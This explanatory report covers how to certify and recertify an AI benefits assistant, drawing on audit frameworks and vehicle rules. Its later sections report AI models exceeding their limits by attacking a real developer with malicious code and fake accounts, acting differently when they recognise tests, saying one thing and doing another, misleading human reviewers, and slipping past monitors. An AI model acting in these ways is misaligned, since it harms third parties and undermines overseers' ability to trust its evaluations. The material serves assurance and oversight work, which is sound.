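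Separate minimums reject more good systems. An assistant with a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests has only a 66% chance of passing all four. Larger samples are a better remedy than lower minimums. Adding requirements does not increase the risk of certifying a bad system, because an assistant that falls short on one requirement must still pass the test for it.

The assessor also needs a rule for inconclusive results. For the 88% requirement, the assistant could pass if the whole 95% confidence interval is at or above 88%, and fail if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the assessor should withhold the certificate or collect more marks under a plan written before the first results came in.

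### Safety cases

Passing all four tests means little if they did not measure what they were supposed to. A safety case is a way to check whether they did. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, defines a safety case for cars as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Whoever writes the safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions for each.

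For the benefits assistant, the main claim about data might be that fewer than 1 ordinary conversation in 1,000 discloses another person's details. It could depend on four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant makes no detectable disclosures in a large sample of conversations | Software found none in 3,600 simulated conversations, each from a different real enquiry | Next year's enquiries will resemble last year's |
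| The software detects at least 85% of disclosures | It caught all 200 planted addresses and 182 of 200 planted paraphrases | Real disclosures are no harder to detect than planted ones |
| Joint claims go straight to staff | The assistant passed on all 299 test conversations about joint claims | The case files identify joint claims correctly |
| Claimants use the version that the assessor tested | Version records match, and so do replies to a set of check questions | The supplier does not change the model without notice |

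The first two rows support the main claim through the zero-failure rule, which requires about 3,520 clean conversations if the software detects 85% of disclosures.

Anyone can now challenge the argument one row at a time. Suppose a caseworker points out that a tenth of joint claims are filed under one partner's name. The third row then fails, and so does the main claim, although no test result has changed.

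The table also shows that the statistical confidence level allows for bad luck in sampling but not for mistaken assumptions. If the four assumptions were independent and the assessor were 95% sure of each, the chance that all four were true would be only 81%.

The provider, which wants a certificate, usually writes the safety case, so the case is likely to be persuasive even if the system is unsafe. For each row, the assessor should work out what evidence would disprove the claim and then look for it.

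### When automated and human results disagree

Suppose the automated grader accepts 95% of 10,000 answers, while caseworkers accept only 82% of the 500 they marked. The average of the two figures is 88.5%, just enough to pass, but it doesn't describe any real set of answers. Chance can't explain the gap either, because the caseworkers' figure has a margin of error of only about 3.4 points. Before anyone averages the results or overrules either side, the assessor should find out why they differ:

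1. **Check the samples.** Have the grader mark the caseworkers' 500 answers. If it accepts about 82% of them too, the marking agrees and the caseworkers simply had harder questions. The assessor then has to work out which sample is closer to real enquiries.
2. **Check the rubric.** If the grader accepts 95% of the same 500 answers, it disagrees with the caseworkers on at least 65 of them. An adjudicator who has seen neither set of marks should review those answers. If the cause is an ambiguous instruction, the assessor should rewrite it and have both sides mark everything again, including the answers on which they agreed.
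3. **Check the grader.** It may have received an old copy of the benefit rules, or only the first half of long answers. If it makes consistent mistakes, the assessor can correct for them using the calibration set. Otherwise the assessor should leave it out.
4. **Check the people.** Caseworkers can also work from an old rule, or mark carelessly at the end of a long session.
5. **Decide, and keep a record.** The report should include the original figures, the explanation and every change. If anybody changed the rubric after seeing results, the final decision needs a fresh sample.

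The assessor should make the same checks when the results are good. Someone who investigates only failures will mostly discover reasons to pass.

Test results that seem to conflict can both be correct. For example, a red teamer may get the assistant to reveal an address from a joint claim, although the software found no disclosures in 3,600 ordinary conversations. The clean conversations don't offset the confirmed disclosure, so the agency has to fix the fault, or the assessor has to exclude joint claims from the certificate and check that those claims go to staff.

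### How the UN combines evidence about driverless cars

Regulators of driverless cars have the same problem, and have chosen to combine methods rather than rely on a single decisive test. In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. One is a regulation for approving vehicles, under an agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. The other is a parallel Global Technical Regulation.

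The approval regulation, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) did not formally notify governments of the draft until 30 July. The regulation will enter into force six months after that unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027.

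Both sets of rules combine an audit of the manufacturer with three kinds of test and monitoring after launch:

| Part | What it contributes for a car | Equivalent for the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of safety management | Evidence that the company can find and fix faults throughout the system's life | Interviews, staff rotas and records of past errors |
| Simulation | Many situations, including some too dangerous to stage | Simulated conversations |
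| Track tests | The real vehicle's behaviour in chosen situations, and a check on the simulator | Scripted cases put through the complete assistant, including the handover |
| Road tests | Situations that nobody thought to stage | A trial with real claimants, in which caseworkers read each answer before sending it |
| Monitoring in service | Failures that all the earlier tests missed | Logs, complaints and regular checks of real answers |

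The manufacturer must then combine the results in a safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the technical regulation, the safety case must show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must demonstrate the credibility of their simulations and their track and road tests. An assessor should copy this rule by comparing simulated claimants with real ones before relying on simulated conversations.

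The UN rules also require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The agency could make a similar comparison by mixing letters from its own staff with the assistant's answers before caseworkers mark them. If caseworkers accepted only 85% of their colleagues' letters, the agency might reconsider requiring 88% from the assistant, or reconsider how it trains its staff.

There is little evidence yet that this combination works. In minutes that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This gives authorities room to judge unfamiliar designs, but two authorities could reach different decisions on the same car. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation (FIA),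 describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

### Four levels of assurance

Car manufacturers run most of these tests themselves, so a reader needs to know how much an outsider has checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI developers. At the lowest level, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could detect attempts by the company to deceive them.

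| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of the model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that are hard to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
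| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, staff from several departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its procedures in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data, records of computing use and relevant staff | Claims about the whole company are very likely true | Highly sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
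| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several independent audit teams | The company is keeping its commitments, even on the assumption that it would cheat if it could | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

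AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet considered feasible in January 2026. To rule out a secret training run, an AAL-3 auditor needs a reliable account of how the company used its computers, which is technically difficult to produce. The auditor also needs software that detects undisclosed training or changes in a model's behaviour, and a way to examine valuable models without exposing them to theft. Developers and auditors had tried one system for testing that protects both sides, but only on small models not in commercial use.

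AAL-4 also requires checks for hardware tampering and record-keeping software that has been mathematically proved correct. Government involvement is probably necessary too. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

These levels are for companies that train their own models, which the benefits agency doesn't do. Its assessor can read the logs, interview staff and repeat the agency's own tests, which is similar to AAL-2. But the assessor can probably only send questions to the underlying model and read the supplier's documents, which is AAL-1 at best. A single level for the whole assistant would hide this difference, so the certificate should describe the two kinds of access separately.

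### Who pays, who chooses and what gets published

Good access is of little use if an assessor who depends on the company's money is afraid to report what it reveals. Charging the same fee for a pass and a fail removes the most obvious incentive to pass a system, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an assessor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. They recommend that auditors avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15% of a firm's annual fees, although there are so few leading AI developers that a specialist firm might struggle to stay under it.

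A developer can pay an evaluator in computing credits instead of cash. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used both about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

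The free credits made METR dependent on the company it was investigating. That doesn't show its findings were wrong, and an inquiry on that scale might have been impossible without the credits. The choice of model may be the bigger problem, because two models from one family may share blind spots, and disclosing the arrangement doesn't remove them. An assessor in that position could have people, or another company's model, check a random sample of the same records.

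The choice of assessor matters as much as the payment. If the agency can interview five firms and hire the one with the easiest test, that firm may be honest but still too lenient. A ministry could choose the assessor from an approved list instead, or the agency could at least disclose every assessor it approached.

A dispute over the choice of assessors followed the White House's 29 September 2026 agreement with AI companies. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the agreement as voluntary and says it calls for four layers of controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical and summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

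Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms. Brundage and colleagues make similar demands, but several of them also work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research. The argument is still sound, because an auditor who helped design a company's controls, for instance, would be assessing their own work, and nothing Desai describes in the accord rules this out.

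Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. On this timetable, they will choose their auditors before the standards are due, so an auditor may end up helping to write the standards or may find that its contract doesn't cover them.

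Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a redacted version. The company should be able to correct factual errors but not to influence the conclusions. The benefits agency could reasonably withhold the exact wording of successful attacks, but it should have to disclose how many succeeded and that the assistant failed. The assessor needs these terms in the contract before testing starts, because the agency has little reason to agree to them after a bad result. If the agency refuses access to something relevant without a good reason, the assessor should assume the worst about it and tell readers about the refusal.

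### Objections to outside assessment

Even an independent assessor can examine the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. For the benefits agency, the equivalent would be an excellent audit of the assistant's factual accuracy that did not cover whether anyone read the difficult cases.

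An assessment scheme should therefore meet at least three conditions: people who could be harmed help set its scope, the assessor can widen that scope if they find something that warrants it, and a bad result has consequences. The agency could meet the third condition by promising before the assessment to switch the assistant off if it fails.

AI developers object that assessors could leak their secrets. This is a real risk, but companies considering a merger manage a similar risk by letting small, separate teams read confidential files under strict rules. AI developers could do the same, or have auditors work on their premises.

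Another objection, usually correct, is that outsiders know less about the system than the engineers who built it. Many of the people who know most about leading models own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would let these experts contribute on specific technical points if they disclose their shares, but would bar anyone with a direct stake from leading the audit. The agency's assessor could find independent experts more easily, because caseworkers from another agency could judge the assistant's advice.

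Cost is harder to deal with. Desai argues that expectations should match the risk, so that small developers aren't shut out. But a small developer can build a dangerous product, and a cheap assessment may include too few tests to detect a rare failure. In that case, certifying a narrower use is more honest than claiming the same assurance from fewer tests.

The objection about payment has the weakest reply, because even an assessor on a fixed fee knows who might hire it again. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, and would require payment from another source at AAL-3. Until such models exist, results that others could reproduce deserve more weight than an assessor's general opinion.

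### Language models as audit assistants

Certification is expensive partly because an assessor may have to compare thousands of pages of policies, logs and contracts with a long list of requirements. Language models can do much of this quickly. In *An Approach for a Supporting Multi-LLM System for Automated Certification*, Muth and Margraf (2025) designed a system to help with certification under IT-Grundschutz, the German government's method for securing an organisation's computers. Certifiers are scarce, and a new EU law increases the number of German organisations that need security plans from about 4,500 to 29,500.

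In the design, one model coordinates the work. Two others answer questions about the standard and the company, and five carry out specific tasks, such as matching the company's equipment to the relevant sections of the standard or checking which measures are already in place. Muth and Margraf have built only parts of it. They tried these on the German authority's worked example of a fictional company, using GPT-4o-mini:

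| Task | Correct at first | After a second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the requirements from the standard | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Find how much protection a business process needs | 92.1% | 95.7% |
| Match 87 items to the right section, best suggestion only | 74.7% | not reported |
| Match 87 items to the right section, any of five suggestions | 86.2% | not reported |

For 12 of the 87 items, the right section was not among the five suggestions, so a certifier who picked the best of the five would get all 12 wrong. Muth and Margraf describe these as small first results, not a full evaluation. GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models, which would probably make fewer mistakes. But fewer mistakes may make people less careful. The researchers warn that people tend to trust models too much, and the researchers leave the final decision and the responsibility for it with qualified experts.

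For the benefits agency, a model could read the procedures and logs, list the passages that bear on each requirement, and point out contradictions, such as a promise to answer within a day when nobody is on the rota. A person can check each of these by reading the passage. Omissions are harder to notice, so the assessor should read a random sample of the documents in full and count the relevant passages the model missed.

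The agency also supplies the documents, so the assessor should make sure they contain no hidden instructions to the model. If the files are confidential, the assessor may need to use a model that runs on its own computers. The model should not decide whether the assistant passes, because nobody can hold it responsible for a bad certificate.

### The certificate's wording

Suppose the agency corrects the faults that the tests exposed and sends joint claims to staff, and the assessor tests the new version on fresh samples. The agency and the assessor have also put figures on the last two requirements. At least 75% of claimants with limited literacy must be able to carry out the advice, and staff must open at least 99% of difficult cases within one working day. Apart from the names, signature and dates, the certificate could read as follows:

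| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| System | Benefits Assistant, version 2.3, consisting of the supplier's model (October 2026 version), instruction set 14, the benefit rules of 1 November 2026, and the connections to case files and the staff queue. |
| Use | Answering claimants' written questions, in English, about housing, disability and unemployment benefits. Caseworkers decide every claim. |
| Conclusion | This version met all four requirements for this use. |
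| Limits | This certificate does not cover joint claims, which the assistant must pass to staff, or other languages, benefits or agencies. It gives no failure rate for deliberate attacks. |
| Evidence: acceptable answers | Caseworkers would accept an estimated 92% of answers (95% interval 89.7% to 94.3%; minimum 88%). The estimate combines 10,000 automatically graded answers with caseworkers' marks on a random 400 of them. |
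| Evidence: disclosures | Software found no disclosures in 3,600 simulated conversations. At 95% confidence, the rate in ordinary use is below 1 in 1,000, provided that the software detects at least 85% of disclosures. |
| Evidence: limited literacy | 37 of 40 claimants carried out the advice correctly (95% interval 80% to 98%; minimum 75%). |
| Evidence: difficult cases | Staff opened all 299 test cases within one working day. At 95% confidence, they would miss this deadline in fewer than 1 case in 100. |
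| Evidence: attacks | In ten days, red teamers and attack software with a claimant's ordinary access found four ways to obtain another person's data. The agency closed all four, and the same attacks failed against this version. |
| Assumptions | Claimants' questions will resemble last year's. Real disclosures are no harder to detect than the planted ones. Case files identify joint claims correctly. The supplier does not change the model without notice. The agency staffs the queue every working day. |
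| Access and payment | The assessor had full access to the agency's logs, procedures and relevant staff. The assessor could question the supplier's model but not inspect it, and relied on the supplier's account of its training. The agency chose the assessor and paid a fixed fee that did not depend on the result. |

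## Why a certificate loses its value over time

The certificate for version 2.3 of the benefits assistant depends on five assumptions, among them that claimants' questions will resemble last year's and that the supplier will not change the model without notice. All five could be true on the day the assessor signs it and false a year later. The argument for recertification, meaning a new assessment and decision, runs as follows:

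1. A certificate is evidence about one system, in one use, from tests that were adequate at one time.
2. The system, its use and the adequacy of the tests all change.
3. Any of these changes can affect a certified property without a visible sign.
4. Anyone who goes on relying on the certificate therefore needs new evidence.

A certificate's wording limits it to a named version, use and set of tests, so the argument that it loses value over time depends on how often things change and how easily people would notice the effects. Brundage and colleagues say that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Eide and Holt (2026) call this the "static certification problem" in *ARC*, a robotics company's proposal for authorising robots. They say that a robot that learns on the job may be substantially different after 90 days. Neither work measures how quickly certificates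 go out of date.

If there were a 3% chance each month that an unnoticed change pushed the assistant outside one of its limits, the chance that it was still within all of them after a year would be only 69%. At 0.3% a month, it would be 96%, and annual recertification would mostly confirm what everyone already believed. The agency doesn't know the actual rate, but it can look at what is likely to change.

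### Changes in the system

The agency rents its model, so the supplier can change the assistant even if the agency does nothing. In an early demonstration, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. The programs had not necessarily become worse, but a product that ran them directly would have stopped working.

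Newer measurements show both improvements and setbacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether Anthropic's models would continue an attempt to sabotage AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.7, never did, but the more capable Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. Refusals to help with safety research were frequent in earlier rounds of testing but almost disappeared in both newer models. A customer replacing Opus 4.6 would have got a different mix of good and bad changes depending on which newer model it chose.

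OpenAI's models also became more likely to attack outsiders during simulated cybersecurity exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did this more often than two earlier OpenAI models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates at which models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise as 0% for GPT-5.5, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the safety filters that customers normally get, and the exercises did not involve benefits advice. But a buyer who assumed that each new version would behave at least as well as the last would have been wrong both times.

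GPT-5.5's score of zero also needs careful interpretation. When it held back, its written reasoning mostly concerned practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, rather than harm or the limits of the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why attack rates rose as models became more capable. A property that depends on a model's weakness can disappear when the model improves, even if nobody has weakened a safeguard.

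The agency might itself fine-tune the assistant, which means training it further on the agency's own examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less. In October 2026, AISI assessed openly available models of proteins whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. Leaving it out worked as a safeguard, but the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. The agency could not apply a failure rate from either study to a benefits assistant, so it would have to test its own fine-tuned version. For example, if it trained the assistant on caseworkers' old letters to give it a warmer tone, the assistant might also learn to mention a partner's circumstances,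 as many of those letters do.

New tools and instructions can change a system even if its model is not retrained. Suppose the agency lets the assistant look up the income of everyone in a claimant's household, so that it can explain how the agency calculated a payment. Its answers probably improve, but it can now open other people's files. The 3,600 clean conversations behind the certificate took place before the assistant had this access, so they are no evidence about whether it would disclose information from those files.

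A larger computing budget alone can make a system more capable than it was when certified. When AISI tested Mythos Preview on simulated attacks against computer networks, the model got further as AISI let it process more text, up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). AISI expected more progress beyond that limit. An assessor who tests a system under a tight budget may therefore underestimate what it can do under a larger one. Naming the model is thus not enough to describe a certified system, though the budget matters more for an agent that works for hours than for an assistant that answers one question.

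The agency could avoid many of these changes by running a fixed, openly available model on its own computers and not changing the instructions. It would still have to update the benefit rules, and it would not get the supplier's improvements.

### Changes in use

Even if a system doesn't change, it can also stop meeting its limits because different people start using it. The certificate records an estimate that caseworkers would accept 92% of the assistant's answers. Suppose a charity begins recommending the assistant to self-employed people, whose cases are more complicated, and caseworkers would accept only 70% of the answers those people receive. Once self-employed people account for more than about 18% of enquiries, the overall rate falls below the required 88%.

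Use also changes when people write in new languages. Gaikwad's experiment with machine-translated requests suggests that good behaviour in English may not carry over. The assistant's certificate covers only English, but claimants may write in Bengali anyway, and the underlying model will probably answer. The agency would then be running an uncertified service alongside the certified one, perhaps without realising.

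Eide and Holt propose that each authorisation cover one robot, doing one type of task at one site. Evidence gathered in a care home would not count towards permission to work in a private house. For written advice, a separate certificate for every office would be excessive, because the offices use the same rules and software. Separate certificates would make more sense if one office used the assistant only for simple questions and another used it for appeals.

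The way staff use a system can also change. Caseworkers decide every claim, and at first they may carefully check the assistant's explanation in the file. After several months of mostly good explanations, they may start to skim. Suppose 8% of explanations are wrong and caseworkers catch three-quarters of the errors, so 2% of explanations contain an error that affects a decision. An update then reduces the error rate to 5%, but caseworkers are now so confident in the assistant that they catch only a quarter of the errors, and the share that affects a decision rises to 3.75%. A test of the assistant alone would show that the software had improved but miss that the service had got worse.

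### Leaked questions, easy tests and new attacks

The tests also become less reliable as their questions leak, which happens when somebody publishes them or a developer trains its next model on records that contain them. Suppose caseworkers would accept 82% of a new assistant's answers to fresh questions, but the assistant has learned perfect answers to 40% of the assessor's questions. It would then score 89.2% and appear to meet the 88% requirement.

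Leakage varies from model to model. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on new school arithmetic problems written to match a famous public test. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models did about as well on both. An assessor therefore needs new questions to find out whether a high score on an old test is genuine.

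Other tests become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *February 2026 progress report* (METR, 2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR enlarged the set in January, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) says that even the new version had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

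This kind of saturation would be a serious problem for a certificate that ruled out a dangerous ability. It is less of a problem for the benefits assistant, because 99% on a random sample of real enquiries is a good result. But the easy questions are a problem when they are used to compare two versions. If every recent model answers the same 480 of the 500 questions correctly, only the other 20 can show that an update has made the assistant worse.

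Attacks also improve. OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded against a model that had resisted older attacks by humans. Better attack software, released a year after the assistant was certified, might find a fifth route to other people's data in an afternoon. The certificate would still describe the first four routes accurately, but it would be much weaker evidence that the assistant could withstand an attack.

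### Systems that recognise tests

A test also loses value if the system behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The best recent evidence comes from an accident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, on 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. AISI had given the models open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but instead targeted a real software developer with no connection to the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the developer's project and created fake accounts to push for the code to be accepted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs.

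In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation of why this happened. The researchers replayed the incident with simulated tools, so nothing could reach a real person. When a long task outgrows a model's memory, software normally replaces the earlier steps with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the developer was real and outside the exercise. Even after 16 such edits, Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

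As the evidence accumulated, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would be out of bounds and harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. Five of the six other models that Järviniemi and colleagues examined in the replay showed a similar gap. An assessor who only questioned a model about its principles could therefore certify it based on principles it does not follow during a long task.

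The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Among newer Anthropic models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5. This looks like a large improvement, and the newer models' stated reasons for stopping were encouraging, since they mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds.

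But the newer models also wrote much more often that they might be taking a test of their behaviour, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognises a test. If it recognised half the runs as tests, its attack rate in the others would be 0.6%, and it would be far safer than Mythos 5. If it recognised 99.5% of them, its attack rate in the others would be 60%, which is no improvement on Mythos 5. Counting mentions of a test doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The researchers say they can't confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause.

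Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools' results were fabricated in 89% of runs. A model that thinks nobody can be hurt might attack more freely, so the 32% attack rate may overstate how often GPT-6 Astra would attack in real life. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a recognised simulation as important evidence. The July incident is a good reason to agree, because Mythos 5 called the developer simulated but attacked a real person.

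Anthropic, writing about similar incidents in its own tests, considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That seems reasonable, but a much milder form of test recognition could make the benefits agency's results unreliable. Suppose the assistant discloses data in 2 of every 1,000 real conversations, twice the limit, but never when it recognises that a claimant is invented. The table shows its chance of completing 3,600 simulated conversations without a disclosure, assuming the software would catch any that occurred.

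| Share of simulated conversations that the assistant recognises | Disclosure rate in the test | Chance of no disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 in 1,000 | less than 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.8 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 90% | 0.2 in 1,000 | 49% |

An update that only made the assistant better at spotting invented claimants would look like a large gain in privacy. The assessor can't fix this by running more conversations of the same kind, because the error is systematic.

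### The limits of expert checking

People's judgement has been the standard for the assistant's advice throughout, but strong models can produce work that experts find hard to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers from before and after the usual training on human approval. The training made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on computer programs, without making the model better at the tasks. The model was weak by today's standards, and the reviewers were short of time, as are caseworkers who have five minutes per answer.

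In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler (2026) notes that METR's figures include tasks that nobody who tried them completed, so METR had to estimate how long they would take. If skilled people can't do a task, they may also struggle to judge somebody else's solution, though some solutions are easier to check than to produce. A computer can run a program or check a formal proof, and a caseworker can look up a savings limit in less time than it takes to work out a whole claim.

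Monitoring software can be fooled as well. Mythos 5 also took part in an earlier incident during Anthropic's own testing. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the incident, because the model's written reasoning contained invalid excuses for its actions.

For now, a caseworker can usually check a short answer about housing benefit. That may change if the agency installs a model that combines three benefits, two years of income and a change of household into one confidently worded page. Suppose 85% of the new answers are acceptable, and caseworkers accept all of those but also miss 30% of the bad ones. They would accept 89.5% of the answers, and the assistant would pass. Correcting an automated grader's results to match the caseworkers' judgments would reproduce their mistakes. The assessor would need a slower check, such as having a specialist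 work out a sample of claims without seeing the assistant's answers.

### How fast the newest models are improving

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, find that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks. If the trend continued for t months, the longest time horizon would grow by a factor of:

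2^(t / 3.6)

| Time | Growth |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times |
| 3 years | about 1,000 times |

Three years of such growth would turn 27 hours into about 14 years of full-time work, which is a reason to be cautious about extending the trend that far. METR's January analysis put the long-run doubling time at about 197 days, or growth of only 3.6 times a year.

Researchers disagree about how much the measure means. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to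 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that work inside AI companies is messier than benchmarks. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times those OpenAI reports from its own work and 41 times those Google reports.

These numbers do not measure the risk of a certified system whose model stays fixed. If the agency freezes its model, its time horizon will be the same next year, however quickly newer models improve. Time horizons also have little to do with the four requirements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that METR expects results to vary greatly between fields. A model with a 27-hour time horizon may be no better at keeping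 a former partner's address private. A time horizon ten times longer does not mean that the risk is ten times greater or that a certificate should last a tenth as long.

The pace of AI progress still affects a fixed system indirectly. Attackers can use the newest models against it, and tests written for last year's models may be too easy or too recognisable for the system's replacement. The agency will also be under pressure to replace the system, because newer models will be better at the job and suppliers eventually retire old ones. Cotra's forecasts show the risk of planning too far ahead. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but by early March she already considered her forecasts much too conservative.

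### Objections to recertification

Cost is the simplest objection to recertification, and it is a good reason not to repeat the full assessment after every change. Reassessing the whole benefits assistant means marking hundreds of answers, recruiting claimants with limited literacy and interviewing staff, and the agency could spend that money on caseworkers instead. But cost is a weaker argument against recertification itself, because some evidence stays valid longer than the rest. For example, new wording in one answer about housing benefit doesn't make last month's interviews about the staff queue unreliable. Simulated conversations are also cheap to repeat, so the expensive human work can go to the requirements that a change is most likely to affect.

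Recertification also favours large organisations, since much of the cost is the same whatever the number of users. If a reassessment cost $60,000, an agency with 200,000 conversations a year would pay 30 cents per conversation, while one with 5,000 would pay $12. Small agencies could share some of the work. For instance, the model's supplier could commission common tests once and give every customer the results, but those tests would not cover each agency's own rules and staff. The fairest remedy is probably public money for small providers of important services. Letting small providers keep old certificates would shift the risk to their claimants, who are no less likely to be harmed than those of large providers.

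A scheme that ended the certificate after every change could discourage security fixes. Suppose the agency's engineers discover that a certain phrase makes the assistant reveal addresses. Under such a scheme, they could keep the certificate only by leaving the fault in place. They should instead be able to install the fix at once and have the assessor test it afterwards. The fault itself should put the certificate in doubt, whether or not they fix it. The test is still necessary because a fix can remove information that people need. For example, a filter that removes every address from the assistant's answers would also remove the one to which a claimant has to send a form.

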